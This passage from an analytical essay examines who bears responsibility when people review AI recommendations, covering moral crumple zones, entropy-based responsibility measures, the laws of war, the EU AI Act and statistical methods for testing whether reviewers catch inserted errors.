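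Filler also argues that any gap results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. An armed force that doesn't understand how a system will behave in a given setting should not use it there, and the people who authorise its use anyway are to blame. Matthias's answer was that modern societies can't do without learning machines. That is plausible for running 16 lifts in a 90-floor tower, but weaker for target lists, which armed forces drew up for decades without such software.

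Much of the disagreement is about whether knowing a machine's error rate gives a person enough control to be responsible for its mistakes. If tests show that software is wrong about 1% of targets, an officer who approves its use for 1,000 targets can expect about ten mistakes but can't say which ones. Matthias considers such statistics useless for assigning responsibility because they don't rule out any particular error. Yet Sparrow accepts that an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for the shells that miss, although nobody can predict which will. In this respect, a system with a known error rate seems more like artillery than like a child soldier.

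Sometimes a machine fails in a way that nobody had reason to expect. Matthias points out that societies already treat some accidents as nobody's fault and share the cost through taxes and insurance. Sparrow accepts that such accidents happen in war, and objects only to weapons for which it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible. On either view, better testing narrows the gap in responsibility by turning unexpected failures into known risks that someone can answer for.

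### When the nearest person takes the blame

After an accident, the public usually holds someone responsible. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that blame tends to fall on the nearest person, even one who had little control. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

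Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the reading the operators used instead was misleading. Managers had also put up with clogged filters for weeks because they didn't want to shut down the reactor. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page story that attributed it "primarily" to human error.

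The second case is Air France 447, whose crew failed to recover from a stall. Airbus already knew that ice could block the speed sensors on this model and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. The stall warning also misled the crew. It stopped when the angle of the wings to the airflow became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and it started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. News reports nevertheless concentrated on the pilots' confusion.

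Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, the pilot is the only part of the system that has officially failed. A decision-support system can have the same effect if its contract requires users to verify every output, because the supplier can then describe any harmful error as a failure to verify.

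Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents because of a software error. Journalists blamed the computer, and patients and families sued the manufacturer. Elish suggests that the technicians were not blamed because the accidents became public only after months of investigation and because the technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned.

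Elish examined a few well-known accidents and studied public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. The operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France 447 did make serious mistakes, so some of the blame they received was fair. The cases show that early accounts of an accident can overlook designers and managers, but they don't show how often.

Experiments give only modest support for the idea that people blame the user of a machine more than they should. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had followed advice from an AI or a human. They shifted slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one (35.7 versus 37.8 for selfish advice), a gap that would hardly matter in a disciplinary hearing. They did not punish people less for following a human than for following an AI.

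*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that people also see the AI and its developer as causes of harm. When a person set the goal and the AI chose how to reach it, participants saw the AI as the greater cause. They also saw the developer as highly causal, which reduced how much causality they attributed to the user. But when the researchers swapped the roles of person and AI, participants always saw the person as more causal, even for the same action. Participants in such experiments learn who did what, whereas after a real accident the public may hear about the operator months before it hears about the software.

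A responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone can occur together. If nobody fully deserves the blame for a wrong decision, an institution under pressure to name someone may blame the person who signed the file.

### Measuring how much the reviewer contributed

Douer and Meyer's measure of causal responsibility could help an inquiry determine whether a reviewer had any real influence. It is based on how well an observer could predict the reviewer's decisions from the machine's output alone. If the observer could predict every decision, the reviewer's share of causal responsibility is zero, and that share grows as more uncertainty remains.

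The measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For a choice between acting and not acting, in which the person acts with probability *p*, it is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The reviewer's share of responsibility is

*H*(decision, given the machine's output) / *H*(decision).

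Suppose a machine recommends action in half of cases and the reviewer departs from its recommendation at random in 2% of them. The reviewer then acts in half of cases overall, so an observer who hasn't seen the machine's output faces 1 bit of uncertainty. An observer who has seen it can predict the decision with 98% confidence, which leaves

−0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14 bits.

The reviewer's share is therefore about 14%, although the reviewer may bear full formal responsibility for every decision. The share is higher than 2% because entropy gives rare departures, which are hard to predict, more weight than a simple count would.

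The share also depends on how often the machine recommends action. If it does so in only 1% of cases and the reviewer still departs from its recommendations at random in 2%, the share rises to about 74%. The reviewer then acts in about 3% of cases, and in two-thirds of those the machine had recommended doing nothing. Two reviewers who depart from recommendations equally often can thus have very different shares, and an employer comparing them would have to allow for how often the machine recommended action to each.

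The share measures a reviewer's influence, not blame. A reviewer who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100%, while one who studied every file for an hour and correctly agreed with the machine each time would score 0%. A reviewer who approved everything unread would also score 0%. That reviewer neglected a duty, unless the employer allowed only ten seconds per file, in which case the fault lies mainly with the employer. A low score is a reason to ask why the reviewer had so little influence, because who deserves the blame depends on the answer.

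Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with a person who makes ideal use of its advice. The person's share fell below 20% once the machine was more than twice as good as the person at telling the two apart, and was close to zero once it was more than three times as good. The results were the same whether the person had to approve each attack or could only stop it. The share rose to between 40% and 50% if the person and the machine used very different thresholds, for example because the person cared much more about avoiding mistaken attacks.

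People don't use advice ideally, so Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model with 60 students. The students played factory inspectors spotting defective items, which tended to be longer than good ones. A red or green light showed a machine's classification of each item. The researchers made the task harder for half the students, and every student worked with both a good machine and a poor one.

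| Student's accuracy | Machine's accuracy | Ideal share for the student | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted the general pattern well. The main exception was the less accurate students with the good machine, who took almost four times their ideal share. They would have done better by ignoring the items and following the light. So giving a reviewer more influence does not always improve decisions, as the earlier figures on false overturns also showed.

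### Whether accountability improves checking

Reviewers who expect to answer for mistakes may check more carefully, but the evidence suggests that this depends on what they have to answer for. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, cites Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) and a 2017 study by Shah and Bliss as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes that there is little research on accountability when people work with machines. In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, students made fewer omission and commission errors if they had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other parts of the work did not bring the same benefit. A benefits office that holds officials accountable for the number of claims they close should therefore not expect this to make them check the software more carefully.

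*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested professional pilots in simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling some of the pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference to their performance, perhaps because pilots already know that a mistake in flight could kill them. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been told they were, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. A personal sense of responsibility might improve checking, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel responsible.

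Software design may affect this sense of responsibility. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that a system can weaken its users' sense of being moral agents, which may then erode accountability. This is a reason to be cautious about screens that present an irreversible decision as one more item to clear from a list.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that even perfectly rational people with complete information will rely too much on AI if their incentives are wrong, and that changing the incentives would help more than training or better explanations. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments fit this view, since people who received rewards and feedback rejected wrong advice about twice as often. But those rewards were for being right, and fear of blame can have a different effect because an institution may punish some errors more than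 others.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 70% chance the software is wrong about a claim. Officials who follow a wrong recommendation get the blame 5% of the time, because they can point to the software. Those who override a correct one get the blame half the time. Following the software then carries a 3.5% risk of blame (0.7 × 0.05), while overriding it carries a 15% risk (0.3 × 0.5). An official who cared only about avoiding blame would follow the software unless they were at least 91% sure it was wrong. Stricter punishment for both kinds of error would not change this. The institution would have to make the two risks more equal, for example by auditing approvals as closely as overrides.

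### What the laws of war require

Three rules limit what armed forces may attack. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty to take precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. These rules appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the duty to verify is also part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified a treaty.

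The duty to verify matters most when officers rely on software. If a database labels a school as an arms depot, an officer who believes the label will expect few civilian deaths. The attack will then seem both properly aimed and proportionate, so only checking the label can reveal the mistake.

"Feasible" means practicable with the information, time and equipment then available. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) explains that commanders may use information from intelligence services but must still assess how reliable it is. It argues that they must also assess the software that processes the information, so having a person approve the strike is not enough. Better technology may also raise the standard that commanders must meet. If software can compare a target with a recent image in seconds, a commander can hardly say that the comparison wasn't feasible.

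Breaking the duty to verify violates the laws of war, but it is not necessarily a crime. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo explains that the war crime of attacking civilians requires a wilful attack. An officer who honestly believes that a building is military does not intend to attack civilians by bombing it. The crime is therefore hard to apply to automation bias, because greater trust in a wrong recommendation makes an officer's mistake more honest.

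Bo argues that gross failures to verify can still serve as evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Based on early reports about Minab, Bo thinks it would be hard to deny that those responsible had at least consciously accepted the risk. That is plausible for commanders who bypassed warnings about old data, if later reports of this are correct, but much less plausible for staff who thought somebody else had checked. Recklessness may also not be enough for a conviction. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians, but the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge.

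Negligence is easier to establish. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, argue that whether an attack was lawful depends partly on what the commander knew or should have known. An armed force can't excuse a mistake by saying a warning never reached the right person if a competent commander would have made sure it did.

Woodcock and Dorsey also worry that software will change what counts as competent. The law compares a commander with a reasonable commander in the same position. If every commander approves hundreds of targets a day with little checking, a court may come to see this as reasonable and treat mistakes that once looked negligent as accidents. No one has shown that this has happened, but the risk is realistic because the standard depends partly on ordinary military practice. Bo's approach offers some protection.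 Planners choose which data a targeting system uses, and Bo argues that setting it up with outdated data is itself a failure to take precautions. An investigator could then examine decisions people made weeks before the attack, when they had time to think.

Investigators need good records to establish who is responsible for a decision. Filler argues that AI can make it easier to hold people to account, because software can log the information people saw and the options they rejected, whereas human reasoning under stress leaves few traces. Woodcock and Dorsey expect the opposite, since systems that merge many sources can make it harder to establish what a commander knew. Both could be right about different systems. A log of the information shown on the screen would help even if nobody could explain how the software produced that information.

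A state can be responsible when no individual is guilty of a crime. Additional Protocol I makes a state at war responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations. Nobody has to prove which officer made the mistake or that anyone intended it. This closes much of the responsibility gap for compensation, but it does not give victims a person who answers for the decision, which Sparrow thinks they are owed.

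The main weakness of state responsibility is enforcement, because few courts can hear a claim against a state for its conduct in war. After the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States paid compensation to the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

### Dividing fault in a civil court

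Civil courts can divide responsibility between several parties, and they usually don't require proof of intent. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla for a crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. The driver had bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through a junction and hit two people beside a parked vehicle, killing one of them. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay punitive damages. Later that month, Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

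The jury could hold both the driver and Tesla responsible because each had a separate duty. The driver had to watch the road, and Tesla had to sell a reasonably safe car and warn people about its limits. A court could similarly divide fault between a doctor who failed to read a scan, a hospital that allowed two minutes for it and a supplier that overstated the software's accuracy.

These percentages measure something different from Douer and Meyer's share. A driver who looks away from the road may have almost no influence on what the car does next, and is at fault for that reason. The division of fault may also be unfair. Jurors can see what a driver did wrong more easily than they can judge a design decision made years earlier, so a moral crumple zone could appear in the percentages too.

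Civil claims over military decisions are much harder to bring. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that helped build the Aegis system. In 1992, a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of all their claims because the deaths had resulted from combat. The judges did not have to divide the fault between the crew and the display it had misread.

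## Testing whether human review works

Courts usually examine human review only after a decision has harmed someone. Regulators can act earlier, and several now require human oversight. Their main rules describe what a reviewer must be able to do, but not how to show that reviewers catch errors.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, medicine and public administration. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the rule on human oversight, requires that reviewers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match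 before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this second check for police and border authorities.

Knowing that a machine can fail gives people only weak protection against its errors. The students in Skitka's flight experiments knew that their aid could fail, and most still followed some of its wrong instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on AI suppliers and does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. A supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many scans a doctor must read in an hour.

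These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU moved the date for most stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one of these standards, on quality management.

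US military policy is vaguer. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that this phrase had not changed since the previous version and was central to the US position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clarify it. A flexible phrase has some advantages, since a crew under missile attack has less time to think than planners choosing targets weeks ahead, but it also makes it hard for an inspector to find anyone in breach.

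The directive also requires realistic testing, and three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, don't need this approval. The directive doesn't cover systems that are not weapons, which probably include much of the software that recommends targets. Putting a person between the software and the weapon can therefore reduce official scrutiny, whether or not anyone has tested how well that person catches errors. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

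US civilian policy also relies on human review. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and new state legislation as examples of a trend towards making human review the default safeguard. Spatola questions the assumption that having a person look at the output is enough to preserve accountability.

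### Green's objection and the replies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. People often can't provide the oversight the policies expect, and as a result the policies can make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about a biased risk score by saying that officials can override it, but that helps little if officials can't tell which scores are wrong. Most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues made results worse when they overrode the algorithm.

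Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require the agency to justify that choice and provide experimental evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm as planned.

Testing whether human oversight works can be expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares this kind of testing with a checklist. An auditor can quickly confirm that staff have been trained and that a stop button exists, but neither shows that the oversight works. Researchers can find out by watching staff use the system and counting the errors they detect, but this takes specialists, the results may not apply to another workplace, and a new version of the software may require a new test.

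Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running a test only if the result is unclear. But an office where staff approve everything unread could tick every box and never be tested. Langer and colleagues also warn that some errors have no agreed definition. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, so researchers can't count unfair recommendations until someone chooses a definition.

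Another reply to Green is that some people do oversee machines well. The child-protection workers in Allegheny County often noticed when a faulty score was too low. This counts against a general claim that people can't oversee machines, but it also supports Green's proposal, because only evidence from the workplace can show which reviewers catch errors as those workers did.

Waiting for proof also leads to avoidable errors if the existing process is worse. Suppose officials working alone are wrong on 20% of claims, and officials using new software would be wrong on 12%. During the delay, officials make eight more wrong decisions per 100 claims than they would with the software. An agency can shorten the delay by testing staff on closed cases while it installs the software. But a test before launch can't detect complacency that develops later, so the agency would need to repeat it after launch.

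### How to run a test

In a sample of cases, reviewers should record their own decision, see the machine's recommendation and then record a final decision. The two records distinguish a reviewer who gave up a right answer from one who would have been wrong anyway. When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

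A doctor who estimates a 20% risk, sees the machine's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% gives the advice a weight of 0.75. This weight measures how far the doctor moved toward the machine's estimate, but not whether moving was wise. Because making an estimate before seeing the machine's can change how people treat its advice, the institution should handle most cases in the usual order.

The software should log how long each review takes and which documents the reviewer opens. A long review time is weak evidence of care, since the reviewer may have stepped away. An unopened document is much stronger evidence that the reviewer did not check it.

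To measure the catch rate, the institution needs cases in which it knows the machine's recommendation is wrong. It can take closed cases with well-established answers, make the recommendations wrong and mix these cases into the normal queue. Airport security does something similar by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags. Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests. The system must stop any decision on a test case before it affects a patient or claimant. Armed forces should insert errors only in exercises.

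Too many test cases would make errors unrealistically common, and so easier to catch. If a machine is wrong in 1% of 1,000 cases, adding 29 test cases with wrong recommendations would raise the share of wrong recommendations to 3.8%. Adding them to 10,000 cases would raise it to only about 1.3%.

The institution also has to count false overturns, where reviewers change a correct recommendation, or it might reward reviewers who reject everything. False overturns are easier to find than missed errors because they are all among the cases that reviewers changed. If reviewers change 100 recommendations out of 10,000, experts can re-examine all 100, but they would have to search the other 9,900 for missed errors.

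Test results should reflect how harmful the errors are as well as how many the reviewer catches. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the main recent aim of oversight seems to be reducing risks to fundamental rights. A reviewer who corrects 20 misspelt names but misses a wrongful detention has not achieved that aim.

The institution should follow up real cases through later diagnoses, appeals and independent checks. It should choose some approved cases at random, because those that lead to complaints are not typical. The independent checks should use fresh evidence as well as the original file.

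### Why 99% agreement can mean almost anything

The heart clinic example showed that reviewers can agree with a machine equally often and still make very different numbers of errors. The agreement rate also depends on the machine's accuracy. In the following example, each reviewer handles 10,000 cases and overturns 100 recommendations, which the inattentive reviewers choose at random.

| | Machine's errors | Errors caught | Correct answers overturned | Final errors |
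|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent machine, careful reviewer | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Excellent machine, inattentive reviewer | 100 | 1 | 99 | 198 |
| Poor machine, inattentive reviewer | 1,000 | 10 | 90 | 1,080 |

All three reviewers agree with the machine 99% of the time. A regulator could not solve the problem by requiring a minimum override rate, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting correct recommendations. Tracking how the rate changes is more informative than the rate alone. If an update doubles the machine's errors and reviewers override it no more often, they are probably catching a smaller share of the errors.

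### How many errors to insert

If a reviewer's true catch rate is *c*, the chance of catching all of *n* inserted errors is *c*ⁿ, assuming that each catch is independent. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors has a 4.7% chance of catching 29 in a row (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047), and anyone less careful has a smaller chance. A perfect score on 29 errors therefore gives 95% confidence that the catch rate is at least 90%. In general, the number needed is

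*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *c*.

| Catch rate to demonstrate | Errors needed if the reviewer catches all | Errors needed if the reviewer misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

At ten minutes per case, 29 errors take about five hours to review and 299 take about 50. Creating realistic cases would probably take more work than reviewing them. The institution must choose the number of errors before the test starts, because repeating a test until someone passes makes a lucky pass more likely.

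Good reviewers often miss errors in a small test. A reviewer who catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching all 29 errors in a test, so missing one or two is a reason to test further rather than proof of carelessness. If a reviewer catches 20 of the 29, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 85%.

Splitting the errors among a team makes the result harder to interpret. If ten reviewers each get about three of the 29 errors, we can learn something about the team's average from a perfect score, but very little about any one member. A reviewer who catches only half of all errors would still have a 12.5% chance of catching three out of three.

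These calculations also assume that the inserted errors resemble real ones. Suppose half of a machine's real errors are visible in the file, such as a wrong name, and the other half come from out-of-date records. A reviewer who catches all the visible errors and none of the others would score 100% on a test made up of wrong names, however many it included, but would catch only 50% of the machine's real errors.

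Test designers should include the faults that worry them most. To test for a mistake like the one reported at Minab, they could put an outdated record of a building in a training database and see whether anyone compares it with a recent image. Changing only the software's recommendation would not test this, because reviewers could catch the error by checking the record. Past errors are useful test cases, but designers can use only the ones that someone found, and these may be easier to catch than the rest.

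### Measuring reliance with and without AI

A catch rate shows whether reviewers correct errors, but not how much of the work they hand over. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, propose measuring this by comparing the steps a person took with the steps they would probably have taken without AI. If the recorded work has *n* steps and the estimated unaided work has *m*, the score is

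(*m* − *n*) / *m*.

Suppose someone completes a task in 100 steps, 15 of them with AI help. If those 15 steps would have taken 60 steps without AI, the whole task would have taken 145 steps. The score is then 45/145, or 0.31, meaning AI saved 31% of the steps.

The method requires a recording of every click and keystroke, with screenshots. One language model groups the recorded actions into steps, and another identifies the steps that used AI and estimates how an average person would have done them without AI. People who rated a sample of the estimated steps found more than 85% of them plausible.

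The researchers tested the score on 40 freelance programmers, who had either one hour or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools when they are short of time. The average score was 0.308 with the four-hour limit and 0.451 with the one-hour limit, a rise of 46%, although the paper's abstract gives 43%. The share of code that came from AI also rose, from 5.2% to 15.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.072). With 20 people in each group, the study is too small to establish that the new score is the better measure.

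The evidence that a high score is harmful is weaker. Programmers with higher scores tended to understand their own code less well, but the correlation was only −0.145. It strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers left out about 30% of participants, who had combined fairly high scores with good understanding. Several of these people had used AI to learn unfamiliar skills, which was a reason to treat them separately, but removing people who don't fit a pattern makes almost any pattern look stronger.

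The score would be harder to use in a hospital or court. A programmer's work leaves many visible steps, but a radiologist may study an image for a minute and click once, and a recording can't show whether the radiologist was thinking about the image. The recording would also capture confidential records. The score may misjudge an expert who would have needed very few steps alone, because it compares them with an average person.

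The score also doesn't distinguish good reliance from bad. A doctor saves steps both by letting software find a blood test and then checking the result, and by accepting the software's diagnosis without reading it. An institution could use the score to notice that its reviewers are handing over more work each month, but it would still have to insert errors to find out whether this matters.

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, compare results instead of steps. They measure the performance of the person alone (*H*), the machine alone (*A*) and the two together (*T*), and calculate the gain over the better one alone:

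(*T* − max(*H*, *A*)) / max(*H*, *A*).

The result is a gain of 11% for the bird-identification experiment described earlier and a loss of 5.6% for the dermatology doctors. This measure is useful because a review that scores below zero needs some justification other than accuracy.

Their measure of dependence, *A*/*T*, is less useful because it compares accuracy and can't show who did the work. A doctor who ignored the machine but was equally accurate would score 1. The bird experiment scores 0.81 (73% divided by 90%), in the range Di Santi and Florida label "AI-dominated", although people were better than the machine at the task and better still with its help. A companion measure of deskilling divides the change in people's unaided performance by the time between two tests. It requires periodic tests without AI, and a fall in performance could have other causes, as in the Polish colonoscopy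 study.

Di Santi and Florida tested their measures only in a computer simulation. In its basic version, people and AI together never outperformed the better of the two alone. They did only after the researchers added a term that let human skill improve the combined result, so the simulation provides no evidence that real teams can do this.

### What an inspector can look for

An inspector who visits for a day can't run a full test, but can look for signs that one is needed. Any such sign can have an innocent explanation.

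| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews take less time than reading the file would | Reviewers read the file earlier | When they opened each document |
| Dozens of approvals arrive within a minute | Reviewers sign the day's cases together after reading them | Activity in the hours before |
| Overrides stay level after a fault or major update | The change did not affect these cases | The machine's error rate before and after |
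| Written reasons repeat the software's wording | A standard form supplies the wording | Whether reviewers can explain a recent decision from the evidence |
| Approval takes one click, but an override needs a supervisor | A wrong override would be especially dangerous | How often reviewers had doubts but approved anyway |

The inspector can also compare the errors that reviewers caught with those discovered later. If reviewers corrected 10 errors in a year and appeals revealed another 30 that they had approved, the reviewers caught at most 25% of the machine's errors. The true figure is lower if some of the people affected never appealed, so the inspector should also ask how people learn that they can appeal. The inspector should then check a few randomly chosen approved cases against new evidence.
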